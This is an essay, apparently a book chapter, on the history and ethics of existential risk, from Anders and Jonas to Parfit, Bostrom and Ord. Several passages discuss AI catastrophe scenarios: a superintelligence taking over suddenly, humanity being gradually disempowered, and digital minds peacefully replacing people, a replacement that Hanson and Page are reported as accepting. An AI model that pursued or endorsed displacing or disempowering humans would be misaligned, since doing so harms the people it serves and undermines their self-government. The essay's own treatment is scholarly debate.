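In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker attacked many of the same people, along with the hope of settling space. The Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković, who has written on existential risk, calls the book a hostile pamphlet. In *The penalty of Adams*, Ćirković (2026) objects to its treatment of existential risk studies, arguing that nobody, including Becker, can have the future they want unless humanity survives. This shows that somebody should study the risks, but not that the present researchers do it well or have chosen the right risks to study.

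Ćirković describes much of the fear of AI as close to hysteria and blames it on a mistake about evolution. He argues that new forms of life do not have to destroy the old ones, since bacteria went on thriving after more complex cells appeared and birds did well in the age of mammals. His position is awkward for anyone who treats the TESCREAL movements as one ideology, because he defends existential risk studies but severely criticizes the concern about AI. His examples are selective, however. Bacteria did not compete with whales for food and land, but the Neanderthals lived much as our own ancestors did and disappeared within a few thousand years of meeting them.

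### Promethean shame

Günther Anders thought that the wish to surpass the human came from shame. In 1942, as a refugee in California, he visited an exhibition of machinery with a friend he calls T. Whenever a complicated machine started up, T. fell silent, lowered his eyes and hid his hands behind his back. Anders concluded that T. was ashamed of how clumsy his hands were compared with the machines. He traced this to a deeper shame at having been born, whereas engineers had designed and made every part of the machines for its purpose. Anders called this Promethean shame and made it the subject of the opening essay of *The Obsolescence of the Human* (1956).

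Anders thought people also envied machines for being replaceable. When a light bulb burns out, someone screws in another of the same design, so the bulb has a kind of immortality that people lack. Transhumanists who hope to copy their minds into computers, and to keep a spare copy, want much the same thing. Elon Musk, explaining why people need brain implants, has complained, much as T. might have, about how slowly two thumbs can type on a phone.

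A transhumanist can answer that people dreaded old age long before there were machines to envy. A woman who wants a new hip so that she can walk to the shops is judging her body by what she wants to do with it. Anders's diagnosis fits better when the machine sets the standard, as when people find their thumbs too slow because a computer can take in text faster than they can type it. Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, objects that Anders blames mechanisation and neglects capitalism. A factory worker who wishes he never got tired may be more afraid of losing his job to the machine than in awe of it.

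Anders is unlikely to have influenced the American transhumanists, because no full English translation of the book came out until 2025. They described the same wish independently, but Anders considered it a sickness.

### What existential risk research protects

Hecker uses Anders and Hannah Arendt to raise a difficulty for existential risk studies. Calling something a loss requires a standard to measure it by. If that standard is the human being as we know it, abolishing the human being is a loss by definition. But many researchers in the field think people should be free to redesign human nature, so they need another standard. Hecker thinks they find it in what technology could make possible. The future then becomes a problem of optimisation and technology humanity's destiny. Arendt had seen the beginnings of this in 1958, when she described in *The Human Condition* a future man in "rebellion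 against human existence as it has been given", who wants to exchange it for something he has made himself.

Researchers can reply that they don't need to know what makes a human life valuable to protect it, just as a doctor doesn't need a theory of health to stop a patient bleeding to death. Bostrom argued in 2013 that our understanding of value may be badly confused, and that we should therefore preserve our ability to recognise what is good and steer towards it. Extinction would end that ability.

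This reply works as long as the danger is murder, but Hecker's analysis still applies to what comes afterwards. People who keep their options open have to decide which changes would leave them able to judge well. A redesign might itself cause a person to approve of it, just as Ellul thought technique shapes the wishes it satisfies. Researchers who measure what humanity could lose by everything technology might do have already answered the question they said they were leaving open. By that measure, a society that stayed human, content and on one planet would have failed, and Bostrom counts permanent stagnation among the existential catastrophes.

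### Peaceful replacement

Suppose that over three centuries people freely choose to have fewer and fewer children because they prefer the company of digital minds. The digital minds look after the last human beings kindly, and the last one dies in comfort at 110. They then carry on with science, music and friendship for a million years.

The economist Robin Hanson would not call this a catastrophe. In a passage that Ćirković quotes, Hanson says that AIs are "literally our descendants" and that natural selection produces instincts to favour one's descendants, however strange they are. The argument is odd because natural selection works through genes, and digital minds would carry none of ours. Even if selection did favour them, that would be no reason for us to approve of them. Hanson's case is stronger without the biology. Parents often accept that their children will live in ways they would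 not choose themselves, and are glad to have them anyway.

Bostrom's definition of existential risk leads to a similar verdict for a different reason. It refers to the extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life", and the digital minds are intelligent and come from Earth. But Bostrom would count the replacement as an enormous loss if the digital minds were not conscious. In *Superintelligence* he imagined a technically brilliant society with nobody in it to enjoy anything, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. Yudkowsky would also ask what the successors care about. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argued that a future that did not inherit human values in detail would contain almost nothing worth having, even if clever minds ran it.

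This disagreement has also divided the builders of AI. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recalls a party where Larry Page, a founder of Google, defended digital life, while Elon Musk kept asking Page how he could be sure it wouldn't destroy everything we care about. Page called Musk a "speciesist", someone who treats a being as inferior just because it is made of silicon.

Huxley would probably have objected to the replacement, because he wanted man to remain man, but Haldane might not have. In a 1927 essay, Haldane described with some admiration human descendants on Venus who no longer regard the individual as an end in itself. Kulveit and colleagues would ask how free the choice was. If young couples had no children because machines had taken their jobs and they could not afford a home, the replacement would be peaceful but hardly voluntary.

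Anders would have thought the replacement of human beings worse if they chose it freely. For him, the catastrophe would have begun when people came to see their successors as the better version, long before the last human died, and he would have attributed their consent to the same shame that made T. hide his hands behind his back. A transhumanist can fairly ask how anyone could ever prove Anders wrong if he takes both resistance and agreement as signs of the same illness. Anyone who shares his sense of loss, but grants that the successors are conscious, kind and happy, also has to explain why the end of human beings is bad when nobody has suffered and nothing else of value has been lost.

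## Human extinction as a separate evil

People who fear extinction usually imagine everyone dying and nobody taking our place, rather than a gentle handover to digital minds. Eight billion deaths would be the worst disaster in history, but many in the AI risk community think extinction would also be bad because it would prevent all later generations from living. This second loss explains much of the priority they give to AI. Hardly anyone before the nineteenth century could have argued this way, because people did not believe that humanity could disappear for good.

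### How extinction became thinkable

The historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan traces the idea that human extinction is a separate evil to the Enlightenment (Moynihan 2020, in *Existential risk and human extinction*). Before then, most educated Europeans assumed that nature never permanently loses anything of value. Aristotle thought people had probably discovered and lost each art and science infinitely many times. When astronomers later accepted that whole planets could perish, they expected people like us to live on other planets, or to arise there. According to Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, Immanuel Kant was ready to bet everything he owned that at least one of the planets we can see has inhabitants. On this view, the end of the Earth would be a small loss, because people like us would still live or arise elsewhere.

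In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) name four changes that undermined this confidence. First, the French zoologist Georges Cuvier showed that huge bones from Siberia and North America belonged to mammoths and mastodons, which no longer existed. Earlier naturalists had supposed that such animals were still alive somewhere unexplored. Darwin then placed people among the animals, which meant that we could go extinct as the mammoth had. Religious accounts of the end of the world gradually ceased to be the only ones. Finally, scientists came to agree on what could kill everyone. Until after the Second World War, the only such cause they agreed on was the slow cooling of the universe. Even in the 1980s, many geologists doubted that sudden global catastrophes had ever happened, until they were convinced by a crater in Mexico left by the asteroid that probably killed the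 dinosaurs.

Moynihan thinks that Darwin also delayed the idea of human extinction, because gradual evolution suggested that a species as successful as ours would leave improved descendants. Victorians worried more about degenerating than about dying out. In his letter on machines, written four years after Darwin's book, Butler likewise foresaw a successor to humanity, with people still alive to serve it.

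Believers had expected the end of the world for thousands of years. In an interview with the Anti-Apocalyptus newsletter, Moynihan denied that this has anything to do with existential risk. He compared the two ideas to words that look alike in two languages but mean different things, such as the English "gift" and the German "Gift", which means poison. At the Last Judgement, God delivers final justice and the dead live on, whereas after extinction the universe would continue without humans and no such justice would be done.

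The distinction is a good answer to critics who call the fear of AI a religious fear in disguise, but it addresses only the fear, not the hope for bliss. Beard and Torres quote Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", in which a posthuman reports "surpassing bliss and delight". Expecting a superintelligence to bring either extinction or bliss resembles belief in Judgement Day more than fearing extinction alone does. This resemblance doesn't prove that anyone took the idea from religion.

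### The bomb

In July 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other scientists and scholars published a manifesto against nuclear war. They wrote that the best authorities agreed that "a war with H-bombs might possibly put an end to the human race", because radioactive dust might drift much further than anyone had expected. The manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. In 2023 well-known experts similarly signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of human extinction from AI. The 1955 signatories had an easier case to make, because the bombs already existed and instruments could measure the fallout.

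The manifesto described how people would die, a few at once and most of them slowly from disease. Günther Anders asked what it meant that humanity could now destroy itself. In his essay on the bomb in *The Obsolescence of the Human*, he said that the sentence "all men are mortal" had been replaced by a new one, that humanity as a whole can be killed. In his view, people had acquired a kind of negative omnipotence, the power to reduce the world to nothing but not to create one from nothing. He thought this condition would last as long as humanity does. Even if governments scrapped every bomb, people would still know how to build one, and would have to keep preventing extinction every day.

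Anders knew the religious tradition well and explained how his view differed from it. He called nuclear extinction an apocalypse without a kingdom, since no better world would follow. In a story he published in 1961, Noah puts on mourning and tells his neighbours that he grieves for the people who will die tomorrow, themselves included. He mourns them now because nobody will be left to do so after the flood. Anders had noticed a loss that a death toll doesn't include, the loss of everyone who could mourn the dead, but it concerned the past and the present more than the unborn.

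The American journalist Jonathan Schell focused on the unborn. In *The Fate of the Earth*, Schell (1982) imagined a substance that sterilises everyone in the world but does no other harm. Nobody's life would be "shortened by a single day", yet humanity would end once the existing population had died. A nuclear war would bring both the deaths of the living and the loss of future generations. Schell feared that people overwhelmed by billions of deaths would fail to see the second loss, which he called the second death. According to The New Republic, he also included the past in this second death, because the memory of everyone who ever lived would disappear with us.

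Schell's sterilisation case does not separate the loss of future generations from harm to the living as cleanly as he wanted. The last people would grow old with no one to bring in the harvest or nurse them, and many would grieve for the children they could not have. Someone who cares only about the living could therefore call the sterilisation terrible. To isolate the loss of future generations, we have to suppose that the last people are content and that machines look after them. That scenario is close to the peaceful replacement that Robin Hanson is willing to accept.

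Schell accepted that humanity might survive a nuclear war. In a passage quoted in Wikipedia's article *The Fate of the Earth*, he allowed that a war might not happen, that the two sides might hold back some of their weapons, that the global effects might be moderate, and that the ecosphere might withstand even extreme effects. His articles first appeared in *The New Yorker* in February 1982. By July, McMahan (1982) was reporting in *The End of the Future* that they had given considerable inspiration to the American campaign against the arms race.

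### Parfit's comparison

Two years later the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit gave the thought its best-known form, on the last pages of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He ranked each outcome as worse than the one before and asked which difference is greater. Measured by deaths, it is the first. The world then had about 4.8 billion people, so the 99 per cent war would kill some 4.75 billion, and killing everyone would add only another 48 million. Parfit thought that most people would choose the first difference and that they were wrong. He held that the second was very much greater, because the Earth will remain habitable for at least a billion years and civilisation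 is only a few thousand years old. After a war that killed 99 per cent, the survivors could eventually rebuild, and nearly all of history would still lie ahead.

Parfit offered this conclusion to two groups who agree on little else. Utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, would mourn the loss of the happiness all those later people would have had. Others, who care most about science, art and progress towards a just world, would mourn the end of those achievements. For the first group, Parfit cited the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick. In a discussion of celibacy in 1874, Sidgwick wrote that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes from a Utilitarian point of view", a remark Beard and Torres also quote. He had therefore already considered something like Schell's case, in which humanity ends without anyone being killed.

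Not even all utilitarians agree. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued that we have a moral reason to make people happy, but that making more happy people is morally neutral. If he is right, nobody is worse off for never having been born, and the second difference consists only of 48 million deaths and whatever the last survivors suffer. Narveson's argument doesn't affect the answer given by Parfit's second group, because one can regret the end of music without believing that it wrongs any unborn musician.

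Parfit was right about what most people think. In a 2019 study, the psychologist Stefan Schubert and two colleagues put the comparison to members of the public, and fewer than a quarter judged the second difference to be greater. The share rose to nearly half when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, and to about three-quarters when participants were told that survivors would go on to a very long and very good future. The first increase supports Schell's claim that the deaths hide the other loss. The second suggests that much of the disagreement is about how good the future will be.

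Schell, Parfit and the astronomer Carl Sagan all made this argument between 1982 and 1984, when fear of nuclear war was at its height. Parfit may well have known Schell's book, since Jeff McMahan, who had studied with Parfit, reviewed it, but Parfit could have developed the point from Sidgwick's work instead. Parfit's influence on later writers is better documented. Bostrom quotes Parfit's comparison at length in a 2013 paper, and Toby Ord, who helped found effective altruism, was Parfit's student.

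### From extinction to lost potential

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, widened the subject. He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction is now one case among several. Bostrom sorted the cases into four kinds:

- A bang is a sudden disaster that ends intelligent life.
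- In a crunch, human life goes on but can never develop into something posthuman.
- In a shriek, a posthuman world does arise, but it realises only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable, perhaps because one group or one machine controls it.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation slowly loses the things we value.

Three of Bostrom's four categories of existential disaster leave somebody alive. He accepted that, under his definition, failing to develop a technological civilisation would be an existential disaster. The wording reflects the paper's origins. In *Existential Risks*, a message to the Extropians' mailing list, Bostrom (2001) announced a draft he had already presented at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded to promote nanotechnology. None of the nuclear writers would have counted survival on an unchanged Earth as a disaster of the same class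 as extinction. But Bostrom's definition also covers the permanent disempowerment that the AI risk community fears, which a definition limited to extinction would leave out.

If the loss lies in the future, its size depends on how many people could live then. Sagan (1983) estimated this number in a *Foreign Affairs* article on nuclear winter. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) gives two more estimates, for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own.

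| Estimate | What it counts | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Sagan: 500 trillion | Everyone still to be born | A constant population, lives of about 100 years, ten million years on Earth |
| Bostrom: 10²³ | Biological people in each century | 10¹³ stars, each supporting 10¹⁰ people |
| Bostrom: 10³⁸ | Simulated lives in each century | The same stars, each powering computers that perform 10⁴² operations a second, with 10¹⁷ needed for one human mind |

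Both calculations are correct. Ten million years contain 100,000 century-long lifetimes, which, multiplied by the nearly 5 billion people alive in 1983, gives about 500 trillion people. Sagan concluded that extinction had stakes a million times greater than a war that killed hundreds of millions. Bostrom's smaller figure is 200 million times Sagan's total, and it applies to each century. For his larger figure, dividing a star's 10⁴² operations by the 10¹⁷ needed for one mind gives 10²⁵ minds, and multiplying by 10¹³ stars gives 10³⁸.

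Some of these assumptions deserve much more trust than others. Sagan assumed only that people would go on living as they do now for as long as he thought a successful species typically lasts. Bostrom's smaller figure assumes that people will settle the stars. His larger figure is 10¹⁵ times greater, but the lives it counts have value only if a computer simulation of a person has experiences.

The doomsday argument, which was popular in the same circles and defended by the philosopher John Leslie, even makes such futures look unlikely. Its premise is that you can think of yourself as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. Perhaps 100 billion people have been born so far. If the final total is 200 billion, you had an even chance of being among the first 100 billion. If it is Sagan's 500 trillion, the chance was about one in 5,000. Being born this early is therefore some 2,500 times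 more probable if humanity ends soon. In 2002 Bostrom thought that the argument might be sound in theory but that applying it to our actual case was a mistake, because some of its conditions do not hold.

### Three waves

Beard and Torres divide existential risk studies up to 2020 into three waves. They stress that the waves overlap and that many researchers have belonged to more than one. They also take sides, treating the third wave most favorably. Torres is the critic who coined the term TESCREAL with Timnit Gebru.

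The first wave of research on existential risk was Bostrom's, and it combined transhumanism with the utilitarian wish for as much well-being as possible. AI was one danger among many. Bostrom ranked sudden extinction disasters, which he called "bangs", roughly by how likely he thought they were. A badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, after the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. He also wanted superintelligence to be developed early, because it could advise people on handling the other dangers. Researchers in this wave mostly studied one cause at a time, tracing the steps from an asteroid, a virus or a machine to the disaster.

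The second wave came with effective altruism after 2009 and brought far more money. Effective altruists need not be transhumanists. In 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord redefined an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. AI became the movement's leading concern. According to Beard and Torres, this was because effective altruists judged that few people were working on how to control a superintelligence and that extra effort could achieve a good deal, not necessarily because they thought AI the most likely cause of disaster.

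Researchers in the third wave, many of them from environmental science, disaster studies and public policy, study what makes a society fragile as well as what might harm it. A modest shock can ruin a society with weak institutions and a single source of food. For AI, this means studying misuse and how increasingly powerful systems interact with politics and the economy, long before any superintelligence exists. Kasirzadeh's work on accumulative risk and Kulveit and colleagues' work on gradual disempowerment continue this approach, although both appeared after the period that Beard and Torres cover.

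Some third-wave thinkers also gave up the idea that extinction is a separate evil. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and philosopher, distinguishes going extinct from being extinct. For her, extinction is bad because of the harm to living people as humanity dies out, and she does not count the missing future as a further loss. On her view, a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone is almost as bad as one that kills everyone, a view Parfit thought mistaken. She complains that the field favors sudden, technological dangers, which make humans look ingenious, over slow ones such as soil erosion. Her complaint applies more to the fear of a sudden takeover by a superintelligence than to the fear of gradual disempowerment.

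### Whose potential?

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that Bostrom's seemingly descriptive definition builds in a moral programme of transhumanism, the utilitarian aim of creating as many happy lives as possible, and a strong form of longtermism. Their best example is a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. Under the definition, this is an existential catastrophe, as is a nuclear war that soon kills everyone.

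Cremer and Kemp think few people would accept that view. In one survey, less than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism, and in a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent of respondents were men. They grant that an unusual view may be correct, but they worry that a small, well-funded group with influence over governments could recommend risky measures on behalf of people who do not share its aims. They want researchers to study extinction and collapse as events, and to leave the question of what makes a future good to a separate and more democratic debate.

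Bostrom can reply that he can put two things in one category without calling them equally bad. When he introduced his categories, he counted both a fatal car crash and a lifetime prison sentence as "terminal" for the person concerned, and nobody would infer that they are equally bad. This defends his definition but not his rule of thumb for moral action, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential disaster. A government that followed this rule strictly would have no reason to prefer a billion years of fair and sustainable life to a nuclear war that killed everyone.

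A second reply is that concern about extinction does not depend on the three doctrines. Bostrom (2013) says in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that "many theories of value" support reducing these risks, and Parfit's appeal to lovers of art and justice is an example. Moynihan also takes up Bostrom's argument that humanity should keep its chance to learn what is valuable. Cremer and Kemp accept that most moral theories condemn extinction but deny that this justifies putting the distant future above living people, and their argument is stronger on this point. Moynihan's point is a reason to keep humanity going and free to change its mind, but it does not show that staying on one planet would be a disaster.

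Their own proposal has a drawback, however. Extinction is fairly easy to define without agreeing on values. Disempowerment is harder, because calling a comfortable life under machines a catastrophe assumes that people ought to govern themselves. Researchers who set aside all such judgements could study whether AI might kill everyone, but they could not explain why comfortable disempowerment should worry anybody.

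### A million medieval years

Suppose that a war destroys industry and kills about 95 per cent of humanity. The survivors recover to about 400 million, roughly the world's population in the Middle Ages, but never get beyond ox-drawn ploughs, windmills and sailing ships. Bostrom thought a failure to rebuild industry like this was possible, since we may have used up the coal and oil that are easiest to reach. If people lived this way for a million years, with an average lifespan of 30 years, about 13 trillion would be born, more than a hundred times as many as have ever lived.

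For Schell, the war would be a horror, but the second death would not have happened, because each generation has children who remember it and 13 trillion people get to live. Hans Jonas, whose main demand was that genuinely human life continue, would presumably agree. Parfit's two groups might disagree. A utilitarian would ask whether lives with so much hunger and so many dead infants contain more happiness than misery. A lover of the arts could point to Dante and Chartres cathedral, but would miss the science more.

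Bostrom's classification of this case depends on what happens after the million years. If the survivors die out without ever rebuilding, it was a crunch and therefore an existential catastrophe. If they rebuild, it was only a very long dark age, which he classes as endurable. He argued in *Astronomical Waste* that, for a utilitarian, even a ten-million-year delay in settling space matters less than one percentage point of existential risk. A farmer in the year 500,000 could not know whether he was living in an existential catastrophe. The case also weakens Parfit's comparison, which assumes that the survivors of the second outcome rebuild. If they never do, then by Bostrom's standard most of what extinction would destroy is already lost, and the second and third outcomes differ little.

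Someone who fears only extinction might even prefer the medieval world. Ord has estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, with AI the largest risk at one in ten. He puts the risk from natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, excluding disease, at about one in 10,000 per century. If medieval people faced only those natural dangers, they would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years, or about 14 per cent if disease doubled the risk. A technological society that faced a one in six risk every century would have about a 16 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years.

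Ord does not expect the risk to stay so high. Like Bostrom, he hopes that humanity can get through a dangerous period and then use its technology to protect itself, for instance by deflecting an asteroid, which medieval people could not have done. If survival is the aim, the case for continuing to develop technology therefore depends on how short that period is.

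## Fear or expected value as the guide to action

Nobody knows how long the dangerous period will last, so people must decide whether to keep building without knowing how much risk that involves. Many longtermists would calculate the expected value of each option and choose the one with the highest. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought nobody had the right to put humanity's existence into such a calculation. He had studied under Heidegger, left Germany in 1933 and later taught in New York. He published *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* in 1979 and an English version, *The Imperative of Responsibility*, in 1984. According to Theis's *Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung* (2019), the book became a standard work for the environmental movement, whose members read it selectively.

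### Jonas's argument

Jonas had already argued in a lecture, *Technology and Responsibility* (1972), that modern technology changes the basis of ethics. Earlier moralists assumed that an act affects people nearby, and soon. Tiarsmith (2013), in *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, gives the example of the Confucian rule against imposing on others what you do not wish for yourself. The rule works well between people alive at the same time, but gives little help with waste that will still be poisonous in ten thousand years. Earlier moralists also did not need to ask whether there ought to be people in the future, because nobody could do much about it.

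People's ability to predict has not kept up with this power. Driving to work is a small decision, but millions of such decisions together have effects that last for generations. *Technology philosophy and faith*, a review in the Claremont Review of Books, summarises the problem as a growing power to act and a shrinking power to foresee the results. Jonas did not expect research to close the gap. He thought even the best ecological forecasts of his day were uncertain, and he made this uncertainty part of his ethics.

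Jonas concluded that when the stakes are very high, people should give the prophecy of doom more weight than the prophecy of bliss. He admits that he is putting it crudely in the original German sentence, which the University of Vienna's *Hans Jonas Textblatt SS 2018* reproduces. His reasoning is more careful. He argues that there are many ways to miss a target and only one way to hit it. In small matters people can tolerate many misses, as evolution can because its changes are small, but they cannot risk even one miss that ends everything. He adds that technologies gain momentum once people depend on them, so people are freer to refuse the first step than any later one.

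Jonas accepted that almost every action gambles with other people's interests, as a driver does with the safety of pedestrians. But he thought nobody may stake everything that others have for the sake of an improvement, because people can live without even the greatest good. He allowed an exception for averting the greatest evil, because people cannot live with it. A statesman may therefore risk his nation's existence if something terrible threatens it, but not to win it a splendid future.

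He did not think the exception covered great technological projects, since people undertake them to improve a life that is already tolerable. He also held that a statesman may not use means that could destroy humanity, even to save his nation. In his view, the existence and the essence of man must never be "made a stake in the hazards of action".

Jonas called his method a "heuristics of fear" because he thought fear helps people discover what they value. "We know much sooner what we do not want than what we want", he wrote. One of his examples was controlling behaviour with drugs. A doctor who calms a suffering patient does something good, but the thought of a school that drugs its difficult pupils may horrify us, and we learn from our horror that we want people to govern themselves. We can learn this even if such a school is unlikely ever to exist. As Dinneen (2014) explains in *Hans Jonas's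 Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, Jonas used these forecasts as illustrations, not proofs. But we can't learn from this kind of fear how probable the danger is, and Jonas needed his separate argument about gambling to get from fear to a prohibition.

People also have to learn this fear. Anyone who pictures a nuclear war is afraid, because they would die in it, but hardly anyone is afraid for people living in 2300. Jonas therefore thought we have a duty to imagine distant harms and then to let the thought of them move us. A sudden takeover by a superintelligence would frighten most people without this effort, but gradual disempowerment is more like the slow ecological ruin Jonas had in mind, which people have to learn to fear.

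Jonas hoped his warnings would turn out to be false because people had acted on them. The abstract of his symposium paper *The Heuristics of Fear* therefore calls him a would-be "Cassandra in reverse", after the prophet in Greek legend whose true warnings nobody believed. He thought it would be very unjust to mock the alarmists later because things had not turned out so badly. He was right that a disaster averted is no evidence against the warning, but it is no evidence for it either, since people who give a groundless warning can claim the same success.

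### Why there should be people at all

Jonas's reason for preventing extinction, unlike a utilitarian's, doesn't depend on how many people could live in the future. Jonas admitted, in a passage that Theis quotes, that it is hard, and may be impossible without religion, to explain why we owe anything to people who do not exist and have no claim to exist. He tried to explain it through metaphysics instead.

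Jonas began by arguing that purposes exist in nature as well as in human minds, since a cat, for example, stalks a mouse in order to eat. He thought we can see by intuition that a world with purposes is "infinitely superior" to a world without any. He also held that only human beings can take responsibility for others, so their first responsibility is to make sure that creatures with this ability continue to exist. His model of responsibility was the newborn child, whose helplessness obliges the adults around it to look after it before they have agreed to do so.

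On this view, a million people who kept humanity going on one planet would fulfil the duty as well as trillions spread across the galaxy. Jonas also didn't think future people could release us from this duty. If our descendants had lost their dignity and did not mind, he would have called their silence "the gravest accusation", because we might have produced their contentment ourselves.

Even sympathetic readers doubt the proof. Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, thinks it comes close to assuming its conclusion, because Jonas puts values into nature from the start. Jonas partly conceded this in an endnote that Dinneen points out, where he says that his axiom "exploits a spontaneous preference" for one of two logically possible alternatives. Someone who thinks a world of unending torture would be worse than an empty one need not share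 that preference.

Tiarsmith also finds the proof untenable but tries to repair it. He argues that people who think a moral principle truly binding cannot be indifferent to whether anyone will exist to follow it. This doesn't seem true of every principle, since the duty to keep promises, for example, gives nobody a reason to make more promises. He is more convincing about why the question matters. If we had duties only to people who will actually exist, a generation could escape those duties by ruining the Earth so thoroughly that nobody was born. A duty to keep humanity in existence, such as Jonas's, rules this out.

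### Precaution and doomsaying

Many scholars credit Jonas with laying the foundation of the precautionary principle, which governments adopted for environmental policy. In the best-known version, from the Rio Declaration of 1992, they agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage.

Guillaume thinks the precautionary principle is very different from Jonas's ethics. The principle is a tool for managing risk. Officials who apply it take provisional measures, weigh the costs, and adjust the measures as scientists learn more. Jonas laid down an absolute duty, expected the uncertainty to last, and thought the mere possibility of the worst outcome could be enough to guide action. Guillaume finds the principle too weak for present dangers because economic considerations moderate it, but he admits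 that Jonas left it unclear how a democracy could put his ethics into practice.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, applies the precautionary principle to AI. It argues from precaution, and separately from the human right to life, that states have an international obligation to regulate AI because of the danger of extinction. States could accept this obligation and still disagree about how strictly to regulate. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected to stronger versions of the principle, which would forbid any activity that might cause grave harm. Forbidding an activity can also cause grave harm, so a government that followed such a rule consistently could neither allow such activities nor forbid them.

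The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy thought the precautionary principle was based on a wrong diagnosis of the problem. In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), he argued that people usually fail to act because they do not believe what they know, and that more research will not change this. A catastrophe seems impossible before it happens and inevitable afterwards. Dupuy therefore proposed "enlightened doomsaying", in which people think of a future catastrophe as already fixed, as they would after it happened, and let this picture move them to prevent it.

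The difficulty with treating a catastrophe as fate is that if people prevent it, it was never part of the future. Dupuy's answer was to leave a small uncertainty about whether the fated catastrophe will happen. He thought nuclear deterrence had worked this way, because both sides saw annihilation as their fate and so avoided it. He built on Jonas and Anders, and often retold Anders's story of Noah, which ends with a carpenter and a roofer offering to help build an ark so that the prophecy may become false. But doomsaying depends on people half believing something that the speaker hopes is untrue. It also gives them no way to choose which catastrophe to treat as fate when each way of avoiding one makes another more likely.

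### Maxipok and Pascal's mugging

Bostrom's rule of thumb, "Maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning one without existential disaster. People can apply it by comparing probabilities, without estimating how many lives the future might hold. In 2002 Bostrom rejected maximin, a similar-looking rule that favours the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He argued that no option reduces the risk of extinction to zero, so the worst outcome is always the same, and under maximin people might as well enjoy the present as if extinction were imminent.

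Bostrom uses huge numbers to explain why existential risk should have priority. Yannick Fritz repeats one of Bostrom's calculations in Umbau's *Philosophy Against the Present* (2023), a critique of longtermism. By this calculation, if 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. The arithmetic is correct, since a millionth of a percentage point is 10⁻⁸, and 10⁻⁸ times 10¹⁶ is 10⁸.

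The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill made a similar calculation about AI. They assumed 10²⁴ future lives, a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and that a billion dollars of well-aimed spending would cut that chance by a hundredth. Each $100 would then save a trillion lives on average. (Fritz gives the chance of catastrophe as 0.001 per cent, but that figure is the reduction in risk that the money buys.) Fritz complains that such probabilities make what may be arbitrary guesses look objective. The complaint is fair, but someone who refuses to estimate a risk still has to decide how much to spend on it.

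Yudkowsky had described a deeper problem in 2007 and named it Pascal's mugging, after the philosopher Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of infinite happiness makes it rational to bet on God. In Bostrom's later version, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to repay him with a thousand quadrillion days of happy life. Pascal thinks the chance that this is true is only one in a quadrillion, but that still gives him an expected gain of a thousand happy days, so he hands over the wallet. If he had been more sceptical, the mugger could have promised more. Anyone who maximises expected value without a limit can therefore be exploited by someone who promises a large enough reward.

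Philosophers have suggested several solutions, none of them generally accepted. One is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but then someone must choose the threshold, and a thousand separate risks just below it may add up to a large one. Another is to cap the value of any outcome, which makes the number of future lives matter much less. A third is to treat a claim as less probable the more people it concerns.

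Critics often call concern about AI a Pascal's mugging, and many people who worry about AI reply that they think the danger is likely. If the chance of catastrophe is anything like Ord's one in ten, the case for concern doesn't depend on astronomical numbers of future lives, because the eight billion people alive today are reason enough. This reply works well for the danger itself but less well for a single donor, whose $100 may have only a tiny chance of making any difference. But a single vote also has only a tiny chance of making a difference, and few people consider voting a Pascal's mugging.

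If Jonas really thought that a mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to act on, he would be an even easier victim than Pascal, because a mugger would not have to name a number. He could just say that humanity will perish unless he gets the wallet. To avoid this, Jonas would have to require some scientific basis for a fear before it counts, and he did want scientists to supply the forecasts. But judging how good that basis is means estimating probabilities again.

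### One project, several rules

Suppose engineers propose a project with a 99 per cent chance of a gain worth a billion lives, perhaps through new medicines, and a 1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. If only those 8 billion count, the expected gain is 990 million lives and the expected loss is 80 million. The net expected gain is 910 million lives, so by this reckoning the engineers should proceed. They should also accept any risk of extinction up to one in nine for the same gain.

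If we also count 10¹⁶ future lives, the expected loss becomes about 100 trillion, and the expected gain is tiny by comparison. The engineers should then refuse until the risk falls to about one in ten million. Jonas would refuse in both cases, however many lives are counted, because the engineers would be staking humanity for an improvement.

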